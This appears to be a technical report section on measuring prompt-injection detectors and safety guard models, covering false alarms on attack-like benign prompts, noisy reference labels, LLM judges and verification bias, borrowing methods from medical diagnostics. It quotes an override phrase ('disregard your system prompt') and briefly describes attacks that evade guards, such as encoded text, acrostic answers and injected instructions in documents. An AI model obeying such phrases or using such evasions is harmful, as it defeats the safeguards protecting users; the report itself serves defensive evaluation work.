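Several benchmarks now collect benign prompts that a classifier might mistake for attacks. NotInject has 339 prompts that contain trigger words such as "ignore". OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that only sound harmful, and evaluators often use the thousand hardest, called hard-1k. PHTest contains similar prompts, including one about how to kill a mosquito.

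PIDS-Bench includes 1,472 such prompts. Shire and Kim picked 872 of them from public conversation and instruction collections because they dealt with security, system prompts or related subjects, and wrote the other 600 themselves. The table compares how three detectors they trained performed on this set and on the benign prompts in the ordinary test data.

| Detector | Ordinary benign prompts flagged | Attack-like benign prompts flagged |
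|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 5.1% | 41% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 47% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 1.2% | 38% |

The DeBERTa-v3 detector was about thirty times as likely to flag an attack-like benign prompt as an ordinary one. Vocabulary explains part of this. A list of suspicious phrases matched 23% of the attack-like benign prompts but only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data. The word-frequency model gave a score of 0.72 to a question about why "disregard your system prompt" is a risky phrase.

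General guard models also make these mistakes, at widely varying rates. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, tested four public guards alongside their own company's. The table shows three of the public guards and the company's larger model.

| Guard model | PHTest prompts flagged | OR-Bench hard-1k prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
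| Polyglot-DC2-Guard (the company's own) | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 23.8% | 82.2% |

A company has an interest in the outcome of such a comparison, but separate tests in *Safety Reconstructed* reproduced the PHTest rates for Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. This report has no separate confirmation of the OR-Bench figures. Some of the disagreement may also be about which prompts are harmless, particularly for gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges each prompt against a written policy.

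The two columns differ so much that a "false positive rate on hard prompts" means little unless the evaluator identifies the prompts. Naming OR-Bench as their source is not enough to interpret the rate. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that a version of Llama Guard flagged only 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, compared with 1.4% of 805 ordinary instructions.

Classifiers that screen answers need to be tested on different hard cases. For example, a classifier may flag a polite refusal of a dangerous request because the prompt is harmful, even though the answer is safe. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes such refusals. The benchmark also includes harmful answers that begin with safe background information, because in most existing collections the harmful content starts near the beginning of the answer.

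#### Confident mistakes

The medical model fits these errors imperfectly. In the glucose example, a person near the cut-off usually gets a reading near the cut-off, so a doctor can repeat the test when the result is close. Shire and Kim found that their DeBERTa-v3 detector scored 32% of the attack-like benign prompts at 0.9 or higher and 63% at 0.1 or lower, with only about 5% in between. Although these prompts are close to the boundary in wording or subject, most of the mistaken scores are far from the threshold.

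Detectors can be confident even when they miss an attack. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors and found that, on average, they gave the attacks they missed a 1% or lower probability of being attacks. A company that sends only prompts with middling scores to a second classifier would therefore overlook most of these errors, and lowering the threshold slightly would catch few of them.

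#### Training on hard prompts

Developers can reduce false alarms on a hard set by training on similar examples. Hashmi and colleagues' detector flagged 65.2% of the NotInject prompts in their test. After they added other NotInject prompts to its training data, it flagged 0.6%.

Shire and Kim found that training a detector on attack-like benign prompts may not reduce its false positives on other hard prompts. They added 419 such prompts to the training data of their DeBERTa-v3 detector. Its false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on prompts they had written themselves, but stayed at 31% on prompts from public collections. Changing the number of added prompts made no consistent difference to the rate on the public prompts. If a developer trained a detector on NotInject, a low false positive rate on NotInject is therefore weak evidence about how the detector handles other security questions.

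### Test sets made only of hard cases

A test set that contains only difficult prompts misleads in the opposite direction. If *h* is the share of benign traffic that resembles attacks, the overall false positive rate is:

*h* × rate on attack-like prompts + (1 − *h*) × rate on ordinary prompts

Shire and Kim's DeBERTa-v3 false-alarm rates were 38% for benign prompts that resemble attacks and 1.2% for other benign prompts. At those rates, the overall false-alarm rate would be 2.0% if one benign prompt in 50 resembled an attack, and 4.9% if one in 10 did. Even at one in 50, the attack-like prompts would cause nearly 40% of the false alarms, and most of those would affect people who write about security.

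Relying on hard cases can also lead a company to choose the wrong classifier. Suppose classifier A flags 0.5% of ordinary benign prompts and 40% of benign prompts that resemble attacks, while classifier B flags 2% and 10%. On a test set of only attack-like benign prompts, B's false positive rate is a quarter of A's. But if 2% of benign traffic resembles attacks, A's overall false positive rate is 1.3% and B's is 2.2%. B has the lower overall rate only if attack-like prompts make up more than about 5% of benign traffic, as they might at a security company but probably not on a recipe site.

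Shire and Kim selected their hard prompts by subject matter, not by whether a particular classifier had wrongly flagged them. Keeping only one classifier's false positives would have given that classifier a false positive rate of 100% on the set and made a different classifier look better simply for making different mistakes. Their results still varied with the source of the prompts. The DeBERTa-v3 detector flagged 37% of the hard prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, but 18% from OpenAssistant and 5% from Dolly.

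Hard sets reveal the kinds of mistakes a classifier makes and whether a new version makes fewer of them. To estimate how often users will see those mistakes, the evaluator also needs to know *h*.

### Sampling and weighting real traffic

The direct remedy is to test on a sample of the traffic that the classifier will screen. Clinical researchers often enrol consecutive patients, which means everyone who meets the entry criteria during a set period, so that nobody can leave out difficult cases. Rutjes and colleagues found that diagnostic odds ratios were 1.5 times as high in studies that did not enrol consecutive patients. For a classifier, a random sample spread over several weeks is usually better than a consecutive one, because 10,000 prompts in a row might all come from one afternoon and one time zone.

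A random sample may contain few of the prompts on which the classifier is likely to fail. An evaluator can deliberately include more of them and then correct for the oversampling, provided that every prompt had a known chance of selection. Suppose a company sorts a million benign prompts by subject and finds that 10,000 concern security. It tests the classifier on 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the remaining 990,000.

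| | Security prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| In the traffic | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| In the sample | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompts that each sampled prompt represents | 10 | 990 |
| Flagged in the sample | 200 | 3 |
| Estimated false alarms in the traffic | 2,000 | 2,970 |

The classifier flagged about 10% of the sample, but the weighted false positive rate is 4,970 in a million, or about 0.5%. The company also learns that the classifier flags a fifth of security questions.

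Weighting makes the estimate less certain, because nearly 60% of the estimated false alarms come from three sampled prompts. The overall estimate would be 0.3% if the classifier had flagged one of the other prompts instead of three, and 0.8% if it had flagged six. The company could reduce this uncertainty by testing more of the other prompts.

The same approach works less well for attacks. If a company uses a crude filter to find suspicious traffic, samples that traffic heavily, and samples the rest lightly, a single attack found in the rest might represent 990 others and dominate the estimate of sensitivity. Public benchmarks usually can't be weighted, because nobody knows how many real prompts one NotInject example represents.

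### Results by attack type, language and domain

When the right weights are unknown, an evaluator can report results for each group separately and let readers apply their own weights. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that STARD recommends reporting how severe the participants' disease was and how accuracy varied between subgroups. They cite an exercise test for heart disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure, so an average would not have suited either group.

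Attack type matters at least as much for classifiers. Biswas set each detector's threshold once, so that it flagged about 1% of a set of ordinary benign prompts, and kept that threshold for every type of attack. Across the three detectors and the attack types, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. All three detectors did badly when instructions hidden in documents changed the form of the model's answer, for example by making it reply in code or in another language. A single sensitivity figure for such a detector mostly reflects the mix of attacks in the test set. If a classifier catches 95% of obvious attacks and 40% of disguised ones, its sensitivity is 84% on a set with four obvious attacks for every disguised one, and 68% on an even split.

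Language can also have a large effect. In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's comparison, Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 of 76% on English prompts and 56% on prompts in five other languages, while Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B had 90% and 88%. The English test sets were different from the others, so language may not account for all of Llama Guard 4's drop. But both guards were tested on the same prompts, and only Llama Guard 4's score fell sharply.

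Results by domain do not carry over well from one classifier to another. Shire and Kim's word-frequency model wrongly flagged 25% of benign legal texts and none of the medical ones. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), the detector LADE, protecting Qwen3-8B, did best on law, flagging 0.5% of legal questions, 4.5% of health questions and 12% of cybersecurity prompts. The legal texts came from different collections, which may partly explain the difference. A law firm would need results from its own classifier on its own documents.

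Domain can also affect the false negative and false positive rates separately. Shire and Kim's DistilBERT detector caught at least 99% of attacks worded for medicine, law and finance, but only 44% of those worded for programming. Its false positive rate on code was 3%, so an evaluator who checked only false positives would have missed this.

Splitting the results by severity as well makes the subgroups small. A test set of 400 attacks divided among five attack types, four languages and two levels of harm averages ten attacks per combination, too few to tell 70% sensitivity from 90%. An evaluator would do better to choose a few important groups in advance and collect enough attacks for each.

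### Rare attacks and private traffic

A developer could make a strong case that this is impractical for measuring sensitivity, because attacks are too rare to sample and real traffic is too private to read. The case is much weaker for measuring the false positive rate.

False alarms are easier to measure because attacks are rare. If eight web pages in a million contain an injection, a random sample of 100,000 pages will contain about one. Almost everything the classifier flags will be a false alarm, and reviewers need to read only the flagged pages, about 100 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They would miss any attacks that the classifier passed, but there would be too few to change the measured false positive rate much.

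Privacy is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the classifier already processes the traffic and a company can publish counts without publishing any text. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, reported the share of production traffic that their system flagged. Companies can also use their traffic to set thresholds. In one of their tests, Kale and Vishwanath chose the threshold that flagged 1% of an application's normal tool outputs, which required no examples of attacks.

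Outside researchers usually have no access to production traffic, but they can use public conversation collections, as Shire and Kim did with LMSYS-Chat-1M. For AI agents, they can replay benign tasks, as Liu did with AgentDojo. Liu also replayed 675 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, which gave 1,533 benign outputs. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one benchmark tended to do so on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Liu cautions that real tool outputs are messier than simulated ones, so exact false-alarm rates will differ in deployment.

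Evaluators have no equally good substitute when measuring sensitivity. They must take attacks from contests, benchmarks or past incidents and insert them into realistic documents, so the result depends on which attacks they choose. Liu compared how well detectors caught attacks on different benchmarks and found rank correlations of only 0.01 to 0.31. Real attackers also change their methods once they learn what a classifier blocks. A company can therefore publish a false positive rate for its own traffic, but it should report its detection rate for a named collection of attacks, as in "95% of the injections in BIPIA".

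## Deciding which prompts are truly harmful: the reference standard

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of the texts labelled as injections in a benchmark. The other 5% may be attacks it missed, or they may be harmless texts mislabelled as injections. The usual formulas count both as misses. As Reitsma and colleagues explain, sensitivity and specificity assume a reference standard without errors, so every disagreement between the test and the reference counts as a mistake by the test.

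QUADAS-3 covers this problem in its target condition domain, where reviewers consider whether the reference standard is adequate, whether researchers applied it the same way to every case, whether the people applying it knew the index test's result, and whether that result formed part of the reference standard. Medical studies often fall short here. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* rated 16 of 28 estimates at high risk of bias in this domain.

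### Where the labels come from

The easiest option is to use the labels that come with a dataset, treating every prompt from a jailbreak collection as an attack and every prompt from a collection of ordinary chats as benign. Some of these labels will be wrong. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write harmful prompts for a benchmark called DiagSafe, and human reviewers rejected 12 of the 336 they checked (3.6%). If those 12 were harmless, a perfect classifier would score a sensitivity of only 96.4% on that sample, and a classifier could reach 99% only by flagging some of the harmless prompts.

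A dataset label can also be correct for a prompt but wrong for the answer to it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, gave 538 risky Chinese questions and statements to four language models. Depending on the model, only 0.9% to 3.4% of the answers were unsafe. When the researchers disguised the queries in 21 ways, 12% to 30% of the answers were unsafe. If someone testing an output classifier copied each prompt's label onto its answer, they would therefore mislabel most of the answers.

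Crowd workers can read the answers themselves, but they may misunderstand a policy or miss technical details that make an answer dangerous. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, recruited people whose main language matched the text and paid them $12 an hour. Ten people saw each item with the relevant safety rule and decided whether the item broke it.

Even experts may lack the information they need to decide whether something is harmful. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), annotators with backgrounds in AI safety agreed less often about malicious image edits than about other material, because they couldn't always tell from an edited image why someone wanted the edit.

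An LLM judge can label thousands of answers cheaply, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. Li and colleagues compared three judges with human labels for 236 answers. Giving the judges a full definition of the relevant type of harm worked no better overall than giving them generic safety instructions. Agreement with the human labels rose when the judges had a rubric for each prompt that listed what would make an answer harmful and what to exempt. Hy3, which had written the rubrics, reached 95% agreement, and the other two judges reached about 90%. Anthropic also uses rubrics to grade answers in its jailbreak tests.

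The choice of judge can change a study's conclusions. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching the judging classifier changed attack success rates by nearly 30 percentage points. The audit *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges became much less reliable on unfamiliar and ambiguous material.

For an AI agent, the evaluator can check whether an attack changed what the agent did. This works best when software can verify the outcome, such as an email sent to the attacker's address. However, the check misses attacks that fail, and an agent may fail to carry out an injected instruction only because it clicked the wrong button. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, two experts gave incomplete, malformed and misdirected actions a separate label, unless the action was itself unsafe. Other outcomes also require judgement, as in *How Brittle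 is Agent Safety?* (2025), where experts had to decide which steps in a long workflow were harmful.

### How often annotators and judges agree

Researchers usually report the percentage of items on which annotators agree, along with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of prompts. If each labels half the prompts as harmful, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.80. If each labels only 10% as harmful, they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa falls to 0.44. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators were unanimous on 92% of answers to one family of jailbreaks and 64% of answers to another, but the kappas were similar, at 0.53 and 0.48.

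The table shows figures from several of these studies and two others, *SalamahBench* (2026), which tests Arabic language models, and *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers requests that include images.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *SalamahBench*: two annotators, safe or unsafe | 86% | 0.71 |
| *SalamahBench*: the same annotators, three categories | 78% | 0.60 |
| *Guarding with Judgment*: two annotators, four possible actions | 86% | not given here |
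| *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*: experts, harmful steps | not given here | 0.82 |
| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*: two experts, 40 borderline cases | 85% | 0.75 |
| *BabelSafe*: individual crowd workers and the dataset's labels for answers | 73% | not given here |
| Li and colleagues: guard models and human labels | 69–87% | not given here |
| Li and colleagues: LLM judges with a generic prompt and human labels | 81–87% | not given here |
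| Li and colleagues: LLM judges with rubrics and human labels | 89–95% | not given here |

Annotators can agree often without labeling accurately. Two annotators who each independently mislabel 8% of items will agree on about 85% of them. Annotators who share a misunderstanding could agree more often than that while mislabeling more items.

Adding annotators helps only if their mistakes differ. In *BabelSafe*, the majority verdict of ten crowd workers matched the dataset's label for 83% of answers, compared with 73% for individual workers. If each worker had been equally likely to disagree with the label on every answer, independently of the others, the majority would have matched about 89%. The shortfall suggests that the disagreements cluster on particular answers. Some of those answers may be mislabeled, since a language model produced the labels.

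### What a 10% error rate in the labels does

It is therefore realistic to assume a reference standard that correctly labels 90% of harmful prompts and 90% of benign ones. Suppose an evaluator uses it to test a classifier with a true sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 99% on 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The reference correctly labels 90 of the harmful prompts, but it also labels 90 of the 900 benign prompts as harmful. The classifier flags about 86 of these 180 prompts, so its sensitivity appears to be 48%. Most of its apparent misses are benign prompts that it correctly passed.

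If the reference and the classifier make independent errors, the general formula is:

apparent sensitivity = [*p* × *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × false positive rate] / [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)]

Here *p* is the share of prompts that are harmful and *r* is the share of each class that the reference labels correctly.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Apparent sensitivity (true value 95%) | Apparent false positive rate (true value 1%) |
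|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 86% | 10.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 48% | 2.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 1.1% |

On a balanced benchmark, the labelling errors make the false positive rate look ten times as high as it is. When harmful prompts are rare, the errors leave the measured false positive rate almost unchanged but make sensitivity look much lower than it is. If one prompt in ten is harmful, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 85% would appear to catch 43% of harmful prompts, and a gap of ten percentage points between two classifiers' sensitivities would appear to be five.

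An evaluator with limited time should start by rechecking the prompts labelled harmful. In the example, rechecking those 180 prompts would remove the 90 benign ones and bring the measured sensitivity back to 95%, even though ten harmful prompts would still be labelled benign.

### When the classifier and the reference make the same mistakes

Errors in the reference standard make a classifier look worse than it is if they are independent of the classifier's own errors, but can make it look better if the classifier shares them. For example, a test set might contain 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, with a reference that mislabels 50 of each and a classifier that has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%.

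| Relationship between the errors | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 73% | 83% |
| The classifier repeats all the reference's errors | 90% | 100% |

In the second row, the 50 harmful prompts that both miss count as correct passes, and the 50 benign prompts that both flag count as attacks caught.

Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, think shared errors are the more common kind in medicine, because mild disease is hard for any test to detect. They describe a study of 212 people with severe coughs, 27 of whom had whooping cough. A bacterial culture, the traditional reference standard, detected only eight of the 27. A newer genetic test detected ten, a true sensitivity of 37%. But it detected five of the eight cases that culture detected, so a study that relied on culture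 would have reported a sensitivity of 62.5%.

Safety classifiers also miss the same kinds of harmful content. Yang and colleagues tested seven guard models on answers in which the first characters of successive lines spelled out harmful content. When the query had asked for such lines, the guards caught between 0.7% and 14% of the unsafe answers. If an evaluator had used one of these guards as the reference standard, that guard would have labelled most of the unsafe answers safe, and the evaluation would have counted the other six as correct when they passed those answers.

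*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge and the system it evaluates may share gaps in knowledge if they come from the same model family, and that agreement statistics cannot reveal those gaps. Of the 49 studies reviewed, 13 involved no human experts.

### Labels that depend on the classifier

Incorporation bias occurs when the index test's result helps to determine the reference diagnosis. It raises the test's measured sensitivity and specificity. Kohn and colleagues also count as incorporation bias cases in which experts merely see the result before deciding. In one study of acute heart failure, two cardiologists made the reference diagnosis from records that included a chest X-ray. The study found that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues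 conclude from this only that the cardiologists gave the X-ray a lot of weight.

The most direct equivalent is to label the test data with the classifier itself or a closely related model. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) took its labels from the consensus of five LLM judges, one of them a Qwen model. Those labels would be a questionable reference for Qwen3Guard, a guard model from the same family, although the other four judges would limit the effect. The judges agreed closely (kappa 0.88), but kappa does not measure how often they were all wrong together.

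Training can have the same effect. If one judge labels both the training data and the test data, the classifier can improve its score by learning the judge's mistakes. A classifier that reproduced the judge's labels perfectly would have a measured sensitivity and specificity of 100%, however often the judge was wrong. Discarding prompts on which the classifier and related models disagree can also inflate the score, because it tends to remove prompts that the classifier gets wrong.

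Even a sensible check on human labels can favour the classifier being tested. *Guarding with Judgment* compared annotators' labels with a separate model's assessment and sent 932 cases to adjudication solely because the model disagreed with two annotators who agreed with each other. This can catch human errors, but if the separate model were the classifier being tested, adjudicators would review the annotators' agreed labels only when those labels counted against it, so wrong labels in its favour would remain.

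Blinding the annotators prevents part of this bias. The experts in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* could not see the automated scores, the reference labels, each other's verdicts or the names of the models that produced the outputs. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, the labelling form displayed the LLM judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls annotators towards that verdict. An evaluator can easily blind an LLM judge by leaving the classifier's verdict out of its prompt, but this does not remove errors that the two models share through training.

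### Correcting for a judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct for it. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this correction to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. People label a subsample, and the evaluator uses their labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then corrects the judge's overall result with those estimates. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity labels 10% of jailbreak attempts as successful. The corrected success rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 5.9%.

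The evaluator can correct a classifier's sensitivity by applying the formula separately to the prompts the classifier flagged and those it passed. In the earlier example with 100 harmful prompts in 1,000, the classifier flags 104 prompts, and the reference labels 83% of them as harmful. The formula raises this to 91%, or 95 prompts. The classifier passes the other 896, and the reference labels 10.4% of those as harmful. The formula lowers this to 0.6%, or five prompts. The corrected sensitivity is 95 out of 100, the true value.

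#### When the correction fails

A small change in the estimate of the reference's specificity can greatly change the corrected sensitivity. If the evaluator in this example estimated the specificity at 91% instead of 90%, the corrected sensitivity would be 86%. At 89%, the formula would give a negative number of missed attacks. Estimating a specificity of 90% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires about 3,500 human-checked benign prompts. The study of product recommendations had only three human-checked items of the relevant kind for its film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

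The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and close to 0 for one that does little better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that J can vary greatly with the model being judged. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Reusing one model's calibration for both could rank them in the wrong order with high apparent confidence. An evaluator should check the judge again for each new model or type of attack.

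A change in prevalence alone causes less error. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of positive cases between the human-checked sample and the test data, the average error of the corrected estimates stayed below 0.7 percentage points.

Errors that the judge shares with the classifier are more serious. Applying the same correction to flagged and passed prompts assumes that the judge is equally reliable in both groups. If the judge tends to miss the same attacks as the classifier, it will be less sensitive among the passed prompts, and the corrected figure will still make the classifier look better than it is. The evaluator can address this by having people check random samples from each group and estimating the judge's error rates separately, but this requires more human labels. The method also treats those human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators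 either agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements.

Latent class models infer the true status of each prompt from the verdicts of several imperfect judges, so they do not require a trusted set of labels. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, which provide just enough information to estimate the prevalence and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The basic model assumes that the judges err independently. If three LLM judges make the same mistakes, the model treats their agreement as evidence that they are right, so it is a poor substitute for human checking when the judges are closely related.

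### Disputed labels

Some disagreements are about the policy rather than the facts. One query in Yang and colleagues' benchmark asked for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures and said that discussing its dangers only created panic. The model translated it accurately. The reference label was "unsafe" because the answer repeated the message without a warning, so a guard model that classified the answer as safe was counted as wrong. Many people would also call the answer safe. No further test can settle what a content policy ought to forbid, whereas a biopsy or later events may settle a disagreement between doctors about whether a patient has cancer.

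A panel can at least apply a written policy consistently. Its members should record their verdicts before discussing a case and should not see the classifier's output. Panels are expensive, so Yang and colleagues concentrated theirs on the harder cases. Three LLM judges first labelled every answer. Experts then reviewed 20% of the answers on which all three judges agreed, 40% of those with a two-to-one split and 80% of those on which all three differed.

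Some datasets add a middle category. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) uses "potentially harmful" for text that shows an intention to help with something harmful but gives no concrete steps, and for benign advice that someone could misuse. A middle category records doubt that a choice between harmful and harmless would hide, but it also adds boundaries to disagree about. In *SalamahBench*, for example, agreement was lower with three categories.

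Evaluators should report results with and without the disputed cases. Yang and colleagues labelled 465 answers as disputed and left them out of their accuracy figures. The guard model YuFeng-XGuard caught 63.5% of the remaining unsafe answers to disguised queries. If all the disputed answers were unsafe, its sensitivity would be between 60% and 66%, depending on how many of them it caught.

That range is narrow because only about 1% of the answers were disputed. But 365 of the 465 disputed answers came from two methods, both using encoded text. For one of these methods, the dataset contains 319 unsafe answers and 150 disputed ones. A classifier that caught 200 of the 319 would have a sensitivity of 63% if the disputed answers were excluded. If they were all counted as unsafe, its sensitivity could be from 43% to 75%, depending on how many of them it caught.

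Evaluators must make a similar decision when a classifier has its own middle category. Qwen3Guard can label an answer as controversial instead of safe or unsafe. When Yang and colleagues counted controversial verdicts as safe, Qwen3Guard caught 45% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 7% of safe ones. Counting them as unsafe raised the figures to 60% and 15%. Evaluators should use the rule the deployed system will follow and state it beside the result.

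## Labelling only what was flagged: verification bias

Human review is expensive, so evaluators often review only the cases that a classifier has flagged. Doctors similarly order biopsies for patients who test positive, but usually not for those who test negative. A study that counts only the patients who had a biopsy therefore leaves out most of the people whose disease the test missed. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias.

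In partial verification, some cases never receive the reference standard and the study leaves them out. In differential verification, every case receives a reference standard, but cases with negative test results get a different and usually weaker one.

### Partial verification

Kohn and colleagues describe a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis. All 1,366 children in the study had undergone surgery, and the reference standard was whether the surgeon found an inflamed appendix. The pain was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis (a sensitivity of 96%) and 95% of those without it (a specificity of 5%).

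The study excluded nearly all the children without pain, because surgeons seldom operate on them, so these figures make the pain look useless as a sign. Some of the excluded children would have had appendicitis, and leaving out those false negatives raised the sensitivity. Many more would not have had it, and leaving out those true negatives lowered the specificity. Partial verification usually has these effects when positive results make verification more likely.

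The error can be very large. In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) reanalysed two older patient datasets, one on diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast, and one on a scan for liver cancer.

| | Diaphanography | Liver scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 900 | 650 |
| Patients who received the reference standard | 88 | 344 |
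| Sensitivity, verified patients only | 78.8% | 89.5% |
| Sensitivity, corrected | 29.2% | 83.6% |
| Specificity, verified patients only | 80.0% | 62.8% |
| Specificity, corrected | 97.3% | 73.8% |

After correction for verification bias, diaphanography appears to miss about seven in ten cancers. The 95% confidence interval for its corrected sensitivity is 13% to 45%, and even the upper end is far below the uncorrected figure.

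Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies.

The surest remedy is to apply the reference standard to people who tested negative. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial did this for PSA, a blood protein used to screen for prostate cancer. According to *Beyond PSA*, the trial recommended a biopsy after seven years to every participant not already diagnosed with cancer, whatever his PSA level. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* reports that biopsies found cancer in 17% of the men with a PSA below 3 ng/ml. An ordinary screening programme would have counted most of those men as healthy.

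### Correcting for the cases nobody reviewed

Suppose a safety classifier screens 10,000 outputs and flags 1,000. People review all 1,000 and find 500 harmful. They also review a random 300 of the 9,000 unflagged outputs and find three harmful.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 300 |
| Harmful among those reviewed | 500 | 3 |
| Outputs that each reviewed output represents | 1 | 30 |
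| Estimated harmful outputs | 500 | 90 |
| Estimated harmless outputs | 500 | 8,910 |

An evaluator who counted only the reviewed outputs would report a sensitivity of 500/503 (99.4%) and a specificity of 297/797 (37%). Both figures are wrong because the evaluator reviewed every flagged output but only one in 30 of the others.

Weighting each reviewed output by the number it represents corrects this bias. The three harmful outputs stand for 90, so the sensitivity is 500/590, or 84.7%. The 297 harmless ones stand for 8,910, so the specificity is 8,910/9,410, or 94.7%. The classifier therefore misses about one harmful output in seven and passes most harmless ones, whereas the uncorrected figures made it appear to miss almost no harmful outputs and raise frequent false alarms.

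Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. The method takes the share of verified patients who have the disease, separately for positive and negative test results, and applies each share to the unverified patients with the same result (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011, *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*). The positive predictive value in the example needs no correction, because half of the flags are right however the evaluator counts the unflagged outputs.

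#### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Three harmful outputs in 300 is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%. The classifier could therefore have missed between 31 and 261 harmful outputs among the 9,000 it didn't flag, and its sensitivity could be between about 66% and 94%. Its specificity hardly changes over the same range.

The corrected sensitivity would have been 89% if the reviewers had found two harmful outputs instead of three, and 81% if they had found four. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example of how much a single missed case can change such an estimate. In a study of a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer, 122 of 435 women received the reference examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no woman whose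 cancer the test had missed, but finding one would have reduced the figure to 70%.

The correction removes bias on average, but it doesn't add information the reviewers never collected. A developer who reports a corrected sensitivity should therefore also report how many missed cases the estimate is based on. In the example, there were three, even though people reviewed 1,300 outputs.

#### The assumption behind the correction

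The method assumes that, among outputs with the same classifier verdict, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to be reviewed. Random selection guarantees this. But many companies find unflagged outputs to review through user complaints, keyword searches or an investigator's suspicion, and those outputs are more likely to be harmful than other unflagged outputs.

Suppose reviewers had chosen their 300 unflagged outputs because they looked suspicious, and had found 30 harmful ones. Multiplying by 30 would give 900 missed harmful outputs and a sensitivity of 36%. But the true number of misses could be as low as 30, if the reviewers had found them all.

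Researchers can relax the assumption if they know what influenced the decision to verify. De Groot and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which uses everything recorded about a patient to estimate the missing diagnosis several times, and the spread of the estimates reflects the uncertainty. The method still fails if the decision to verify depended on something nobody recorded. An evaluator can't tell from the available data whether that happened, so they have to rule it out in advance by choosing which cases to verify at random.

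### Different reference standards for flagged and unflagged cases

Differential verification is harder to notice, because every case has a label. The elbow extension test is a quick check for a broken elbow. A patient who can't fully straighten the arm tests positive. In the study that Kohn and colleagues describe, all 647 adults with a positive result had an X-ray. Of the 311 with a negative result, 58 had an X-ray, which revealed two fractures. The other 253 had follow-up instead of an X-ray, which found three with elbow problems.

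A follow-up call would miss a small fracture that healed without causing trouble, whereas an X-ray would detect it. Kohn and colleagues use the fracture rate among the 58 to estimate that the follow-up missed about six fractures, which would raise the number missed by the elbow test from five to 11. De Groot and colleagues reanalysed the study and found that the corrected probability of having no fracture after a negative test fell below the desired 97%.

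Sensitivity and specificity both come out too high in a case like this, because patients whom the test wrongly cleared count as correctly cleared. They come out too low if the disease becomes detectable only during follow-up, because a patient who was healthy on the day of the test then counts as a missed case.

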